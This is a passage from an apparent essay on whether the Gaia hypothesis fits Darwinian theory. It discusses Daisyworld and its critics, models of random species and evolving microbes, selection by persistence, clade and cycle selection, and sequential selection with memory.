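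Saunders applied the same mathematics to blood sugar, which insulin lowers and glucagon raises, and Boyle notes that he took the idea from the Gaia hypothesis. Microbes could provide another example. *A synthetic microbial Daisyworld*, by Maull and colleagues, models a design in which two engineered microbes prefer the same acidity, but one makes acid and the other makes base. According to the review *Synthetic Ecosystems*, acid conditions favour the base-producers and alkaline conditions favour the acid-producers, so the two populations keep their vessel's acidity steady. This worked in simulations over a wide range of acidity in the incoming liquid. The design shows that the daisies' colours and the planet's sunlight aren't essential, because any two populations will do if they share a preference, have opposite effects, and each gains when the other's effect has gone too far.

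### Is the regulation built in?

Doolittle objects that Daisyworld's regulation is "baked in", and Boyle explains why this objection is serious. The two hormones that control blood sugar work well together because natural selection favoured animals in which they did. In Daisyworld, Watson and Lovelock supplied the two opposing controls themselves. They gave both species the same optimum temperature and had each change in temperature favour the species that reverses it. Natural selection has no general tendency to produce such pairs.

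Boyle asks what would happen if the white daisies had a colder optimum than the black ones. White daisies would then cool the planet, benefit from the cold, spread, and cool it further. Kirchner argues the same about Gaia in general, that feedbacks through living things can amplify a change as easily as reduce it. Wood and colleagues describe a test of such a case in 1991 by the climate scientist Ralph Keeling, who added a plant he called kudzu to Daisyworld. Kudzu is as dark as a black daisy but grows best at 33°C. At temperatures where black daisies would normally dominate, kudzu drove them out and then heated the planet until the white daisies died as well. Kudzu alone regulated the temperature poorly, and eventually all life disappeared from a planet that black and white daisies would have kept habitable.

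Watson and Lovelock had foreseen part of this objection. In one version of their model, white clouds formed in the warm air rising over black daisies, so black daisies cooled the planet too. The white daisies then had no advantage at any temperature and died out. The black daisies still kept the planet's temperature stable, although below their optimum. Watson and Lovelock attributed this to the fact that growth peaks at an optimum temperature. Whether organisms warm or cool the planet, they eventually reach a temperature beyond which further change in that direction slows their own growth, and their effect on the temperature weakens. Boyle's cold-loving white daisies would therefore stop cooling the planet once they made it too cold even for themselves.

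That rebuts the claim that runaway change must go on without limit. It gives the Gaia hypothesis much less support, since the temperature at which the change stops might suit one hardy species and kill nearly everything else. Boyle adds that if physical limits on growth always halted such changes in time, life could never drive itself extinct, and the Gaia hypothesis would have nothing to explain.

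Wood and colleagues, one of whom (Timothy Lenton) is a leading defender of Gaia, concede that the original model is a special case. A black daisy changes the temperature around itself in the same direction as it changes the planet's, so selection for the local effect also produces the global one, a coincidence they say isn't particularly common in the real world. The model also assumes that even a tiny patch of daisies has its own microclimate. They mention an unpublished version on a grid that did not regulate temperature at all when new daisies sprouted black or white according to each colour's share of the whole planet's population. Regulation returned when each seed came from a neighbouring plant, because a successful patch could then expand with its mixture of colours intact.

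Arthur and Wilkinson reply that Daisyworld only had to prove that regulation *can* emerge from interactions between life and its environment, which people had doubted. They add that critics like Doolittle ignore the many later models. I think both sides are right about the 1983 model. It refuted the claim that planetary regulation needs foresight or cooperation, but it left open how often organisms that produce regulation would arise. Answering that requires models whose organisms were not chosen to produce regulation.

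### Cheats and evolving daisies

Dawkins proposed a daisy that saves energy by not making pigment but still benefits from the climate that the other daisies maintain. In 1992 Lovelock added a grey daisy of this kind and gave it a higher growth rate. According to Wood and colleagues, it made little difference, and in 1998 Stephen Lansing and colleagues found the same pattern without the higher growth rate.

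In the model's equations, a grey daisy that reflects 50% of the light has the same temperature as bare ground, which is 22.5°C when black and white daisies coexist. That is the best temperature for growth, so grey daisies invade. But they have no effect on the planet's reflectivity. Under a bright star, once they crowd out too many white daisies, the planet warms, the grey patches become too hot, and white daisies regain the advantage. Grey patches then settle 2.5°C above the optimum and white patches 2.5°C below it. Under a dim star, black and grey patches settle at the same two temperatures, with black the warmer. The planet's average temperature at the three brightnesses in the table becomes about 21.7°C, 24.7°C and 22.9°C, so the cheats make the climate a little more even.

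These daisies avoid the fate of the cloud-making microbe in Boyle's example because their pigment helps the daisy that makes it. A black daisy in the cold is warmer than its neighbours and leaves more offspring, whether or not anyone else benefits. This is a good reply to Dawkins for Daisyworld, but it depends on the special feature that Wood and colleagues conceded.

Other modellers let the daisies evolve. In 1997, Werner von Bloh and colleagues put them on a two-dimensional grid and let each offspring's colour differ slightly and at random from its parent's. Their planet stayed almost exactly at the optimum temperature over a wide range of stellar brightness, because selection favoured whichever shade suited the current brightness. Regulation broke down progressively once more than about 41% of the cells became infertile, when barren ground split the vegetation into separate islands. Lenton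 and Lovelock (2001) also found that random mutation of colour, followed by natural selection, can produce temperature regulation and extend its range.

In 1998 David Robertson and Jennifer Robinson let the daisies' preferred temperature evolve towards whatever temperature prevailed, and even slow adaptation weakened the regulation. As the world warmed, black daisies adapted to the warmth instead of giving way to white ones. Lenton and Lovelock objected that these daisies could flourish near absolute zero. When they lowered the growth rate of daisies whose preferred temperature was far from a physical ideal, a form of regulation returned. Wood and colleagues add that organisms able to adapt perfectly to any conditions would not need to regulate them. Both points seem fair, but they imply that regulation depends on how strictly chemistry limits adaptation compared with how much organisms can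 change their surroundings, which no daisy model can settle for real organisms.

When both colour and preferred temperature evolve, the outcome depends on how fast each mutates. Hywel Williams and Jason Noble found in 2005 that regulation fails if colour mutates much more slowly than preferred temperature, but returns if colour mutates fast enough. If colour mutates faster still, the planet holds one temperature for a long period until the star becomes too bright. Regulation then collapses, and the planet settles at a higher temperature.

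Wood, Ackland and a colleague ran a similar model on a grid in 2006 and got regular oscillations lasting hundreds of daisy generations. When daisies were plentiful, cheats spread, such as dark daisies that preferred heat. The cheats made conditions worse for all daisies, including themselves, but still did better than their neighbours. The population then crashed. Patches that happened to contain no cheats survived best, and they expanded and restored the climate until cheats appeared again. Dawkins was therefore right that cheats could arise and do damage, but they didn't destroy life on the planet because they did the most damage where they lived.

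### A hundred species chosen at random

These results may still depend on the modellers' choice of assumptions. *Environmental regulation can arise under minimal assumptions* (McDonald-Gibson, Dyke and colleagues, 2008) identifies the main one in Daisyworld and many similar models, which is that a trait that helps regulate the planet must also benefit the organism that has it. The paper presents a model that regulates on weaker assumptions. *The Emergence of Environmental Homeostasis in Complex Ecosystems* (Dyke and Weaver, 2013) takes this approach much further.

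Dyke and Weaver's model has 100 "biotic components", which may stand for species or groups of species. Each is most abundant at one value of an environmental variable, drawn at random between 0 and 100, and becomes scarcer on either side of it along a bell curve with a width of 5. Each also pushes the variable up or down with a random strength, in proportion to its abundance. The direction of the push is unrelated to the value at which the component is most abundant, and components don't compete. They then applied an outside force, like the brightening star, that pushed the variable upward with increasing strength.

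The variable stayed almost constant for long periods, rather than rising steadily, while the organisms' combined effect on it grew to cancel the outside force. Then it jumped to a higher value and stayed there. In a version with four environmental variables, a sudden shock moved the system from one stable state to another.

Two components form a pair of reins if the one that prefers low values pushes the variable up and the one that prefers high values pushes it down. Each has a one-in-two chance of pushing the right way, so a random pair works one time in four. With 100 components, the sum of their pushes moves above and below zero as the variable increases. Each point where the sum changes from positive to negative is stable, because the components push the variable back after a small change in either direction. Adding components increases the expected number of stable points up to a limit,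 which depends on how wide the range of preferences is compared with each component's tolerance.

This partly answers critics who ask why stabilising feedbacks should outnumber destabilising ones. They don't need to, because a random collection of organisms produces both, and the system moves away from the destabilising points and settles at the stable ones. Once it has settled, many components still push the variable away from their own optimum, while others hold it in place. Dyke and Weaver conclude that regulation can emerge and last even if organisms gain nothing from their effects on the environment.

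The model also partly answers Boyle's doubt that the by-products of life should favour habitability any more than the products of lifeless chemistry do. Organisms exert no push at values where none of them can live, so at least some of them must survive at any stable point they create, whereas a stable point that comes from rocks and sunlight alone could be uninhabitable.

Adding more environmental variables weakens the result. The number of stable points grows exponentially, but the chance that a system starting at random stays within habitable limits on its way to one of them falls roughly linearly. The Earth has many such variables. Dyke and Weaver note that its complexity built up gradually, so a random start may be the wrong comparison, but they did not test this. They also assumed that organisms respond much faster than the environment. That may hold for ocean heat, which changes over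 thousands of years, but not everywhere, and their earlier work found that other timescales could greatly reduce regulation. The traits of the components in their model never change, although they report that a closely related model with mutation behaved similarly.

### Microbes in a flask

In 2007, Williams and Lenton modelled microbes instead of daisies. Their flask model simulates a vessel of well-mixed liquid that receives nutrients and contains microbes whose traits can mutate. The microbes take up nutrients, release waste, reproduce and die. Arthur and Wilkinson cite the model against the charge that Gaian models assume their conclusions, because its rules cover only how individual microbes reproduce and mutate. Recycling still emerges, since waste is an unused resource and a mutant that can feed on it will spread. In time one microbe's waste becomes another's food, and the same nutrients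 support a larger population. These recycling loops last for long periods, broken by sudden changes.

Microbes in the flask recycle waste by feeding on it, so none has to act for the good of the community and cheating is not a problem. But recycling is not the same as regulation. Microbes in the model also alter their surroundings as a by-product of growth, and Williams and Lenton found that a fast-growing "rebel" mutant sometimes shifted conditions away from those to which the rest of the community had adapted. This caused population crashes and occasionally extinction. The irresponsible mutants Doolittle described can therefore arise in the defenders' own model.

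Later versions connect many flasks so that microbes can spread between them. According to *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, regulation of conditions such as temperature tends to emerge and persist in these versions, and when conditions change abruptly, the average effect of life tends to oppose the change. Selection among individuals can't be the cause, since a microbe that improves its flask helps its neighbours as much as itself. Selection acts instead between ecosystems on the same planet, because flasks whose microbes happen to improve conditions become more crowded, and their inhabitants spread into flasks where microbes have made conditions worse.

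This mechanism requires places that differ from one another. It might work in soils or lakes, where each community partly creates the conditions it lives in, but all communities share one atmosphere. The relevant models for the global climate are therefore still Daisyworld and the models with random species.

These models refute the strongest form of the evolutionary objection. Selection among individual organisms can be enough to hold a planetary variable steady, without selection among planets or organisms that make sacrifices for others. Such regulation is a by-product in Hermida and Okasha's sense, and whether a planet that regulates itself this way has a goal is a further question. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, makes the stronger claim that a single changing system like Gaia can accumulate adaptations without belonging to a population. The models don't establish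 how likely regulation is, because that depends on the limits on adaptation, the number of variables and how fast organisms respond.

Watson and Lovelock called the step from their result to the Earth "rather tenuous", but they sketched how it might work. Suppose that life on the whole removes carbon dioxide from the air and that cold limits its growth. If the planet cools, barren polar regions expand, organisms remove less carbon dioxide, and the gas builds up and warms the planet again. This regulation depends on cold being what limits life. On a planet already too hot for most of its organisms, warming would kill organisms, carbon dioxide would build up, and the planet would warm further.

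## Can differential persistence replace reproduction?

According to Hermida and Okasha, a stabilising feedback that begins as a by-product can acquire a function if selection among larger systems then maintains it. Planets and ecosystems have no clear offspring, so selection among them would have to work through differential persistence, in which some things last longer than others because of their make-up. Even if none of them reproduce, the durable ones make up a growing share of those that remain. Doolittle, once a leading critic of Gaia, now thinks this selection by survival could make the hypothesis acceptable to Darwinians.

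### A grove that outlives its trees

The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard began with organisms that seem to succeed without breeding. One of his examples is Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah that looks like a forest of about 47,000 trees but is a single plant, whose trunks all sprout from a root system that grew from one seedling. A trunk lives for about 110 years on average, while genetic estimates put the whole plant's age at 12,000 to 37,000 years.

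Biologists usually measure fitness by counting offspring, which misses Pando's long survival. Bouchard (2008), in *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages*, proposed measuring it instead by how long a lineage lasts. Pando can still adapt, because shoots in good soil thrive and send out more roots while those in poor soil die. As the grove grows, it shades out the seedlings of other plants and can better withstand grazing by deer and moose. In a passage that Doolittle quotes, Bouchard wrote that in such systems "adaptive change is obtained through slow accumulation of changes among the parts".

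Bouchard later applied the idea to communities of many species. In *Ecosystem Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction*, he argued that models based on variation and persistence can fully accommodate ecosystems, unlike models based on populations and reproduction. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, gives microbial communities, tumours and the chemical networks that preceded life as further examples of structured things that last without clearly reproducing.

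Pando is a weaker precedent for Gaia than it first appears. Its trunks multiply, and new ones resemble the old, so ordinary selection among trunks may explain much of its success. Bouchard accepts that the usual account may be adequate for clonal plants once the connecting roots are severed. We also can't tell whether Pando's features, rather than luck, explain its age without comparing it with aspen groves that died.

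### A million planets

In 2014 Doolittle proposed a more general model, which starts with things that can't reproduce and go extinct at random times. If nothing about them affects their risk of extinction, the last few survivors "will have simply 'been lucky'", and they will be no different on average from the things that died. If some features reduce the risk, the survivors become more and more likely to have them.

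A formula gives the size of the effect. Let *p*₀ be the share of durable things at the start, *s*₁ their chance of lasting through one period, and *s*₂ the chance for everything else. After *t* periods, the expected share of durable things among the survivors is about

share = *p*₀*s*₁ᵗ / (*p*₀*s*₁ᵗ + (1 − *p*₀)*s*₂ᵗ)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1% of a million inhabited planets happen to regulate their own climates. In each period, a regulating planet has a 0.9 chance of staying inhabited, and any other planet has a 0.7 chance.

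| Periods | Regulating planets left | Other planets left | Regulators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1% |
| 10 | 3,487 | 27,965 | 11% |
| 20 | 1,216 | 790 | 61% |
| 30 | 424 | 22 | 95% |

After 30 periods, nearly all the surviving planets regulate their climates, although no planet competed with another or produced a new one. Regulators became typical because the other planets died faster, even though about 96% of the regulators died too.

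Selection by survival therefore explains what survivors are like, but not how the first 10,000 planets came to regulate themselves, since they could do so from the start. According to *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, this kind of filtering can leave only biospheres with features that help them last, but it gives a biosphere no tendency to acquire such features. Arthur and Wilkinson call selection by survival almost a tautology, because it amounts to saying that surviving things have properties that enabled them to survive. Applied to the Earth in its simplest form, they say, it is little more than the anthropic principle, which here means that nobody could study a planet on which life had died out. They still think it is useful as a null model, a baseline that any richer theory should improve on.

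Doolittle's model goes further, because its members can acquire durable features. In the planet example, a planet with a 0.7 chance of surviving each period lasts a little over three periods on average, and one with a 0.9 chance lasts ten. So a planet that happens to acquire a first stabilising feature has about three times as long to acquire a second, and the second gives it more time to acquire a third. Doolittle compares this with cumulative selection among things that reproduce, where having more individuals, rather than more time, makes the next improvement more likely. Arthur and Wilkinson agree that selection by survival has real explanatory power if the survivors also change.

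### "A pale analogue"

Godfrey-Smith had already argued that persistence is a poor substitute for reproduction. His *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) places reproduction "at the center of Darwinism", and Hermida and Okasha quote him calling selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". He reasoned that when things can't multiply, one type can become more common relative to another only while the whole population shrinks, so selection can do little to explain where new traits come from.

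Suppose that in each period one planet in 10,000 gains a further improvement. Over 30 periods, the dwindling regulators would gain about ten improvements in all. If a copy of a randomly chosen survivor replaced every planet that died, the regulators' share would follow the same curve from 1% to 95%, but there would always be a million planets, and the regulators would gain more than 1,100 improvements. Without reproduction, selection also depletes the population it acts on. If there were only 1,000 planets at the start, there would be a nearly two-in-three chance that no life would be left anywhere after 30 periods.

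Doolittle argues that differential survival doesn't have to create new features, because organisms supply them, having evolved them for other reasons. He claims only that Gaia should contain more stabilising features than chance or selection among organisms would produce on their own, not that it has anything like the integrated complexity of an animal. For example, bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated bacteria (lateral gene transfer). Viruses and other mobile pieces of DNA carry the genes across because this helps them to spread. As a side effect, microbial communities adjust quickly to new conditions, and nutrients keep circulating through repeated upheavals. Biospheres with a lot of gene transfer should therefore last longer and be more common among old biospheres, even though gene transfer began for a different reason.

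This seems a fair reply to Godfrey-Smith, but it means that survival only preserves features that selection among organisms has already produced. Bourrat similarly accepts Gaian adaptations only if some process at a lower level, such as that of ecosystems, is also at work. He also notes that persistence can lead to complex structures if the survivors grow enough to make up for what has been lost. Pando meets this condition because it can spread into the ground that other plants leave, but a living planet doesn't grow when another planet dies.

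### From many planets to one

Okasha once dismissed selection without reproduction as uninteresting because decaying atoms and demolished buildings undergo it too. He and Hermida now accept it as genuine natural selection. They agree that it requires neither competition nor offspring, and that it can give a feature a function. They object to the next step in Doolittle's 2014 argument, that if a surviving lineage is likely to have acquired durable features, the same must hold when there was only ever one lineage.

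Hermida and Okasha use an example from Elliott Sober to explain the problem. Suppose all the children in a school class are unusually good at music. Perhaps each had intensive training from an early age, or the school admitted only children who passed a difficult music exam. Training would explain why a particular child plays well rather than badly. The exam would explain why the class contains these children rather than others, but it didn't make any of them musical. Natural selection works like the exam. Selection among many planets is therefore the wrong kind of explanation for why the Earth has stabilising feedbacks when it might have lacked them.

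Doolittle still has a point, because the share formula also gives a probability. If a planet picked at random from the million has survived all 30 periods, the chance that it regulates itself is 95%. In the same way, the long survival of life on Earth could be evidence that something about this planet favoured survival. But the strength of this evidence depends on numbers that nobody knows. If one in 10,000 planets regulated itself at the start, that chance would be about 16%. And even if the Earth does have stabilising features, they may not be the reason life survived.

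Hermida and Okasha compare the persistence of a single biosphere to one toss of a coin. If a coin slightly biased towards heads lands heads, a single toss can't show whether the bias or luck was responsible. Biologists distinguish selection from luck by looking at how a trait fares across a whole population, which isn't possible with one biosphere.

The obvious way to get a population of biospheres is to look beyond Earth. Hermida has argued that there may be natural selection among forms of life that originated independently across the universe, and she and Okasha regard this case as relatively unproblematic. But such selection would explain why surviving biospheres tend to have stabilising features, whereas the Gaia hypothesis is supposed to explain why Earth has stayed habitable for so long.

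### Clades as the missing population

Doolittle thinks the missing population was on Earth all along. All known living things descend from one organism or species, the last universal common ancestor (LUCA), which lived at least 3.5 billion years ago. LUCA was already a fairly sophisticated cell, so it must have had contemporaries. Some of them probably founded lines of their own, all of which died out. Doolittle suggests that these lines may have died out because their genetic material was less stable, their genetic code was worse, or they were less able to exchange genes.

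A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. Clades can't reproduce, because any new species that arises within a clade is part of it. They can only last or go extinct, so selection among them must act through survival. Doolittle argues that a clade is more likely to survive if it has many species that live in many different ways and places and help one another by recycling nutrients and exchanging genes. None of these is a property of a single species. On this view, the living part of Gaia is the clade that outlasted the others, and its recycling and stabilising feedbacks can be adaptations of that clade.

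Doolittle uses a chemostat, a vessel in which bacteria grow at a constant density, to illustrate how selection among clades can differ from selection among their members. In his example, a mutation makes a cell's descendants vary in the temperature at which they grow best. If the vessel stays at one temperature, this variation is a handicap, because many of the descendants are badly suited to it. If the temperature fluctuates, the variable line usually has some members that can grow, and it outlasts the uniform lines. The useful property, variability, belongs to the whole line of descent, because no single cell varies in this way.

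Hermida and Okasha accept that selection among early clades may have happened, but they argue that it was too early to account for most of the features that the Gaia hypothesis is meant to explain. LUCA's rivals must have disappeared long before those features appeared. Doolittle answers that clades "continually make their own populations". He holds that the branches of today's tree of life are competing now, and that some future organism could become the ancestor of everything alive. Hermida and Okasha see little reason to expect one branch to take over. If one did, they add, the biosphere would lose much of its diversity and would probably become less resilient.

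Clade selection also doesn't fully solve the problem of organisms that benefit without contributing. Doolittle writes that what looks like altruism in a species is self-interest at the level of the clade. This is plausible for gene exchange and edibility, since organisms with the same biochemistry can use each other's genes and eat each other much more easily than a clade with a different biochemistry could. But a clade that steadied the planet's temperature would steady it for rival clades too. Clade selection therefore explains why living things are so closely interconnected better than it explains why they would regulate the climate.

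### The song and the singers

In 2017 Doolittle suggested that the units of selection might be the planet's biogeochemical cycles rather than groups of organisms. In these cycles, elements such as nitrogen pass through living things and their surroundings and back again. Doolittle and Inkpen (2018), in *Processes and patterns of interaction as units of selection*, set out the theory more fully under the slogan "it's the song, not the singer". The song is the cycle, and the singers are the microbes that carry out its steps.

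Nitrogen shows how a cycle can outlast the species that carry it out. Some microbes take nitrogen from the air, others turn the resulting ammonium into nitrate, and others turn the nitrate back into gas. If every microbe now living on nitrate died, nitrate would accumulate. Any microbe that could use it, whether through a mutation or through a gene acquired from a neighbour, would have plenty to live on, and the cycle would resume with different microbes. Doolittle describes this as the cycle "recruiting" organisms, though it does so only by leaving a substance in the environment that some organism can benefit from using.

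According to Doolittle, the nitrogen cycle's persistence affects which genes exist. Genes for using nitrate are common today partly because the cycle lasted and kept it possible to live by using nitrate. Doolittle uses the philosopher David Hull's distinction between replicators, which are things that get copied, such as genes, and interactors, whose success or failure determines which replicators get copied. An organism's body is an interactor, and he thinks a cycle can be one too. Interactors have to reappear, but they needn't descend from one another. This avoids the problem that a regrown forest has too many parents, because the pattern of interactions recurs wherever the species come from.

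A sceptic can accept the facts about the nitrogen cycle and still deny that cycles are selected. Boyle, Moody and colleagues (2025), in *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants*, treat this view as the default that Doolittle's theory has to improve on. On this view, cycles are by-products of organisms feeding on one another's waste, and chemical conditions and selection among organisms are enough to explain them. For selection to act on cycles as well, there must be different versions of a cycle, and some must outlast others because of how they differ.

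But it is hard to say what counts as one cycle. Hermida and Okasha point out that it can be unclear whether two cycles are rival versions of the same thing or partners that support each other. They add that Doolittle's Gaian adaptations require all the cycles to form one larger unit that includes the whole biosphere. There is only one such unit, so the lack of a population is again a problem.

### Two nutrient cycles in competition

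Boyle and colleagues built a simulation to show how cycles could be told apart. It represents a well-mixed body of water with one essential nutrient in three chemical forms. Each form flows in at a steady rate and drains away in proportion to how much is present. Four species of microbe convert one form into another:

- Species A turns form 1 into form 2.
- Species B turns form 2 back into form 1.
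- Species C turns form 1 into form 3.
- Species D turns form 3 into form 2.

The nutrient can therefore cycle through a short loop (A and B) or a long one (C, D and B). Each species has room for 1,000 individuals, only some of which carry out the conversion. Mutation turns converters into non-converters ten times as often as the reverse, because an ability is easier to break than to create. In the standard setting, converters have a small advantage that grows with the supply of the form of the nutrient they use.

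Species B belongs to both loops, so the system might contain two cycles or one cycle with a branch. Boyle and colleagues think there is no good way to decide between these as long as people define cycles only by what happens inside them, and that the problem is worse for real cycles, which are far more entangled. They propose to distinguish cycles by their effects on the rest of the planet.

In the simulation, by-products of A and B combine into a substance that gradually acts on a locked store, much as warming might act on frozen greenhouse gas. The store is released only after all of it has reacted. A positive feedback then pushes a climate variable into a new state, which suppresses the growth of species C. Without C, the long loop stops, leaving only the short loop.

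This outcome depended on how slowly the climate processes ran relative to the biological ones. When they ran 10 times more slowly, the store ran out and the short loop displaced the long one, but at 20 times more slowly, the store never ran out and nothing changed. Boyle and colleagues then varied the strength of selection, the mutation rate and the strength of the climate effect, averaging 1,000 runs for each combination. With the climate effect switched off, the nutrient circulated most when selection strongly favoured converters in all four species, as the default view would predict. With a strong climate effect, the short loop usually drove out the long one, sometimes even when selection strongly favoured the long loop's converters. Selection never favoured one loop's converters over the other's.

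In this case a cycle lasts because of its effect on the planet, and it seems to pass Hermida and Okasha's test for selection at a higher level. A converter in species A gains nothing over its non-converting rivals by harming species C, so selection among individuals within a species doesn't explain why the short loop wins. But Boyle and colleagues chose which species the climate would harm, and the long loop would presumably have won if the by-products had suppressed A. The simulation also had only two competitors and one contest, far short of a million planets. It shows that selection among cycles is a coherent idea, but not that it is common.

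Boyle and colleagues used a second model to estimate how common this process might be. A mutually beneficial link between organisms and their surroundings has to arise, survive the natural selection that may undermine it, last long enough to affect the whole planet, and then affect which such links last. Their best guess at the probability of all four is about one in twenty. They conclude that the process probably matters only in rare, major reorganisations of the planet's chemistry, and say that it doesn't resemble the step-by-step building of complex adaptations.

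Their main historical example is the rise of oxygen about 2.3 billion years ago. Photosynthesis that releases oxygen and respiration that uses it can loosely be seen as one cycle, and the older oxygen-free metabolisms as another. The first cycle made most of the planet uninhabitable for the second. The feedbacks that then kept oxygen high had nothing to do with why photosynthesis first evolved, just as the causes of a mutation have nothing to do with whether it is useful.

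This example also raises a problem for Gaia, because a cycle can outlast its rivals by making the planet unfit for them. In the simulation, the average amount of the nutrient fell after the long loop disappeared, which Boyle and colleagues call a form of the tragedy of the commons. They stress that their cycles compete and are not guided towards an optimum for the planet. Selection among cycles favours those that last, and these may not keep the planet fit for life in general.

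### Does Gaia need to be Darwinian?

Arthur and Wilkinson, who defend Gaia, think that much of this effort is unnecessary. Doolittle assumes that Darwinians will take the hypothesis seriously only if natural selection made Gaia probable. Arthur and Wilkinson reply that this is like physicists refusing to believe in evolution until particle physics explains it. They note that economists can say both that mass unemployment caused a recession and that the recession caused mass unemployment, and nobody objects to treating the economy as a whole as a cause. They also doubt that changing Darwin's theory to make room for Gaia will win over sceptical biologists.

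Doolittle describes his project as purely verbal, and Arthur and Wilkinson also think his chemostat argument would be more convincing as a simulation. They point to Williams and Lenton's flask model, which is similar but includes many species that interact with their environment. They find little in Doolittle's account about the air, water and rock that make up the nonliving half of Gaia. Boyle and colleagues' simulation partly addresses both complaints, though it represents climate as a single abstract variable.

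Arthur and Wilkinson are right that persistence can explain something whether or not biologists call it Darwinian. But giving up the label doesn't answer Hermida and Okasha, whose objection is about which fact gets explained. They accept that an explanation that isn't Darwinian may still be a good one, but deny that it would make the Earth's stabilising feedbacks adaptations, with the function of keeping the planet habitable. Arthur and Wilkinson also suggest that selection among the successive states of a single system, in which unstable states end quickly and stable ones last, may apply to Gaia more directly than survival among many separate things.

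## Can a single biosphere be shaped by repeated collapse and recovery?

The Earth has only one biosphere, but it has passed through many states, some of which lasted much longer than others. Sequential selection is the idea that a planet can become well regulated because unstable states end quickly and others replace them, until the planet reaches a state that lasts. Lenton, Daines and colleagues (2018), in *Selection for Gaia across multiple scales*, proposed it to explain the kinds of regulation that selection among organisms or ecosystems can't.

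The connected flasks described earlier could regulate their temperature because each flask had its own conditions and its microbes felt the effects of their own activity at once. But oxygen and carbon dioxide mix through the whole atmosphere, and their levels change slowly. Lenton and colleagues give residence times, meaning how long a substance typically stays in the air or sea, of 1,000 to 10,000 years for nitrogen in the ocean, 100,000 to a million years for carbon dioxide, and one to ten million years for oxygen. As Doolittle had objected, such delays are far too long for the changes to benefit or harm the microbes that caused them.

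### Ashby's homeostat

Sequential selection comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals. In the late 1940s W. Ross Ashby, one of its founders, wanted to explain how the nervous system regulates itself. According to Lenton and colleagues, he built a machine called the homeostat out of four bomb navigation devices from the Second World War. It had to keep four variables, linked by feedback connections, within set limits. Whenever the variables went outside their limits, the machine rewired its connections at random until it reached a wiring that held them steady. It then kept that wiring until an outside disturbance was strong enough to restart the search.

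Ashby called this property ultrastability. The homeostat needs no mechanism for identifying good wiring, because bad wiring triggers its own replacement, but the search takes longer as the machine gets more units. Lenton and colleagues see the same problem in Dyke and Weaver's model of randomly chosen organisms, where each extra environmental variable made the system less likely to settle within habitable limits.

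### Collapse as a search

Lenton and colleagues apply the same principle to a planet, where near-fatal crises do the rewiring:

1. Life begins, and organisms evolve some new ability that changes their environment.
2. If the change improves conditions for them, they multiply and change the environment further, until they push it past the point that suits them best. More growth then makes conditions worse, so growth slows and the environment settles.
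3. If the change makes conditions worse from the start, growth may slow soon enough to limit the damage. But the damage may come too late for that, or it may set off a runaway process in the lifeless parts of the planet, such as the spread of ice.
4. In that case the planet approaches the limits of habitability. It might freeze almost completely, for example, and leave life only in a few places warmed by volcanic heat.
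5. The crisis removes the organisms that caused it, along with many others. The survivors spread, evolve new abilities and start the process again.

A stable state lasts until a new ability or an outside shock upsets it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one new state in ten is stable, and that stable states last a billion years while unstable ones last ten million. Over ten typical states, the planet spends a billion years in the stable one and 90 million years in the other nine. An observer at a random time would have a 92% chance of finding it stable, although most of its states were unstable.

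The process also depends on luck, because some life must survive every crisis. If each collapse has a one-in-ten chance of killing everything, life on this imaginary planet has about a 53% chance of reaching its first stable state. If the risk is three in ten, the chance of reaching that state falls to 27%. Even a biosphere that reaches a stable state may lose it. In the Greenhouse World model, organisms alter the temperature of a shared atmosphere while new species occasionally join them at random. Lenton and colleagues report that these communities typically reached stability 10 to 30 times before a global extinction, which could happen when a new species set off a runaway change.

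Sequential selection also has no way of improving a stable state. Lenton and colleagues call it "satisficing rather than optimising", meaning it stops at the first arrangement that is good enough. An eye can improve over many generations because each version builds on the last, but the homeostat discards a failed wiring completely. Hermida and Okasha point out that a planet's next stable state need not suit life better than the previous one.

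W. D. Hamilton foresaw this limitation in a letter that partly inspired the proposal. He imagined a complex system "learning" through repetitions in time alone, but he was sure that natural selection, which has repetitions in both time and space, was much more powerful.

### A ratchet that keeps what survives

The search would be more powerful if a planet didn't start from scratch after each collapse. Arthur and Nicholson (2019), in *Selection Principles for Gaia*, combine sequential selection with a reservoir of diversity that serves as a memory. They suggest that the Earth could store this diversity in several ways. Dormant microbes can persist in soil or sediment as a seed bank, some species can survive a crisis in less affected places, and lateral gene transfer can spread useful genes between species. Later recoveries then draw on a richer stock of organisms than earlier ones. Arthur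 and Nicholson infer that the system should tend to grow and become more resilient.

Their work uses the Tangled Nature Model, a simulation of many species evolving together. Lenton and colleagues describe an earlier version, in which species could raise or lower how many individuals their world could support. New species sometimes caused the established community to collapse, and fast-growing species tended to replace it, so the total population gradually rose. Larger populations left less room for newcomers, and collapses became rarer. Communities that damaged their environment had smaller populations and collapsed more easily.

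Memory could make a large difference in the earlier example, which uses invented numbers. Suppose the chance of landing in a stable state starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with each recovery, because the survivors bring more to the next attempt. If each collapse still has a one-in-ten chance of killing everything, life's chance of eventually reaching a stable state is 77%, compared with 53% without memory.

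*Does Gaia Play Dice?* (2023) calls this process "Sequential Selection with Memory", to distinguish it from the version that Lenton and colleagues proposed, and studies it with very simple probability models. It holds that a greater variety of species and ecological functions gives a biosphere more ways to become stable. Hermida and Okasha reply that the link between diversity and resilience is less straightforward than it may seem. They find it plausible that later states of the biosphere are more resilient than earlier ones, but don't think this would show that selection had favoured resilience.

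Steadying the climate through its by-products doesn't make a species more likely to survive a global freeze. The survivors are the organisms that can tolerate the cold, and they may have played no part in the old feedbacks. A ratchet is more plausible for functions that many unrelated organisms share, such as the steps of the nitrogen cycle, because a collapse is less likely to eliminate every organism that performs them. Lenton and colleagues say it is unclear how much memory genes, or the organisation of the biosphere, can carry on a global scale.

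### Finding a phrase with one lock

Arthur has since developed a general theory of what such a memory makes possible. His theory of cumulative selection applies to any system with features that can change, and it has three conditions:

1. Variation: the features change at random over time.
2. Differential persistence: some states of the system last longer than others.
3. Memory: a state lasts about as long as the states that came shortly before it.

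A change that makes the system less durable soon gives way to another, while one that makes it more durable lasts longer. The third condition rules out leaps to unrelated states, so the system can build on what it already has. None of the conditions requires a population or offspring. Arthur shows that his conditions become Lewontin's recipe when the system is a population of reproducing organisms, so he treats natural selection as one kind of cumulative selection.

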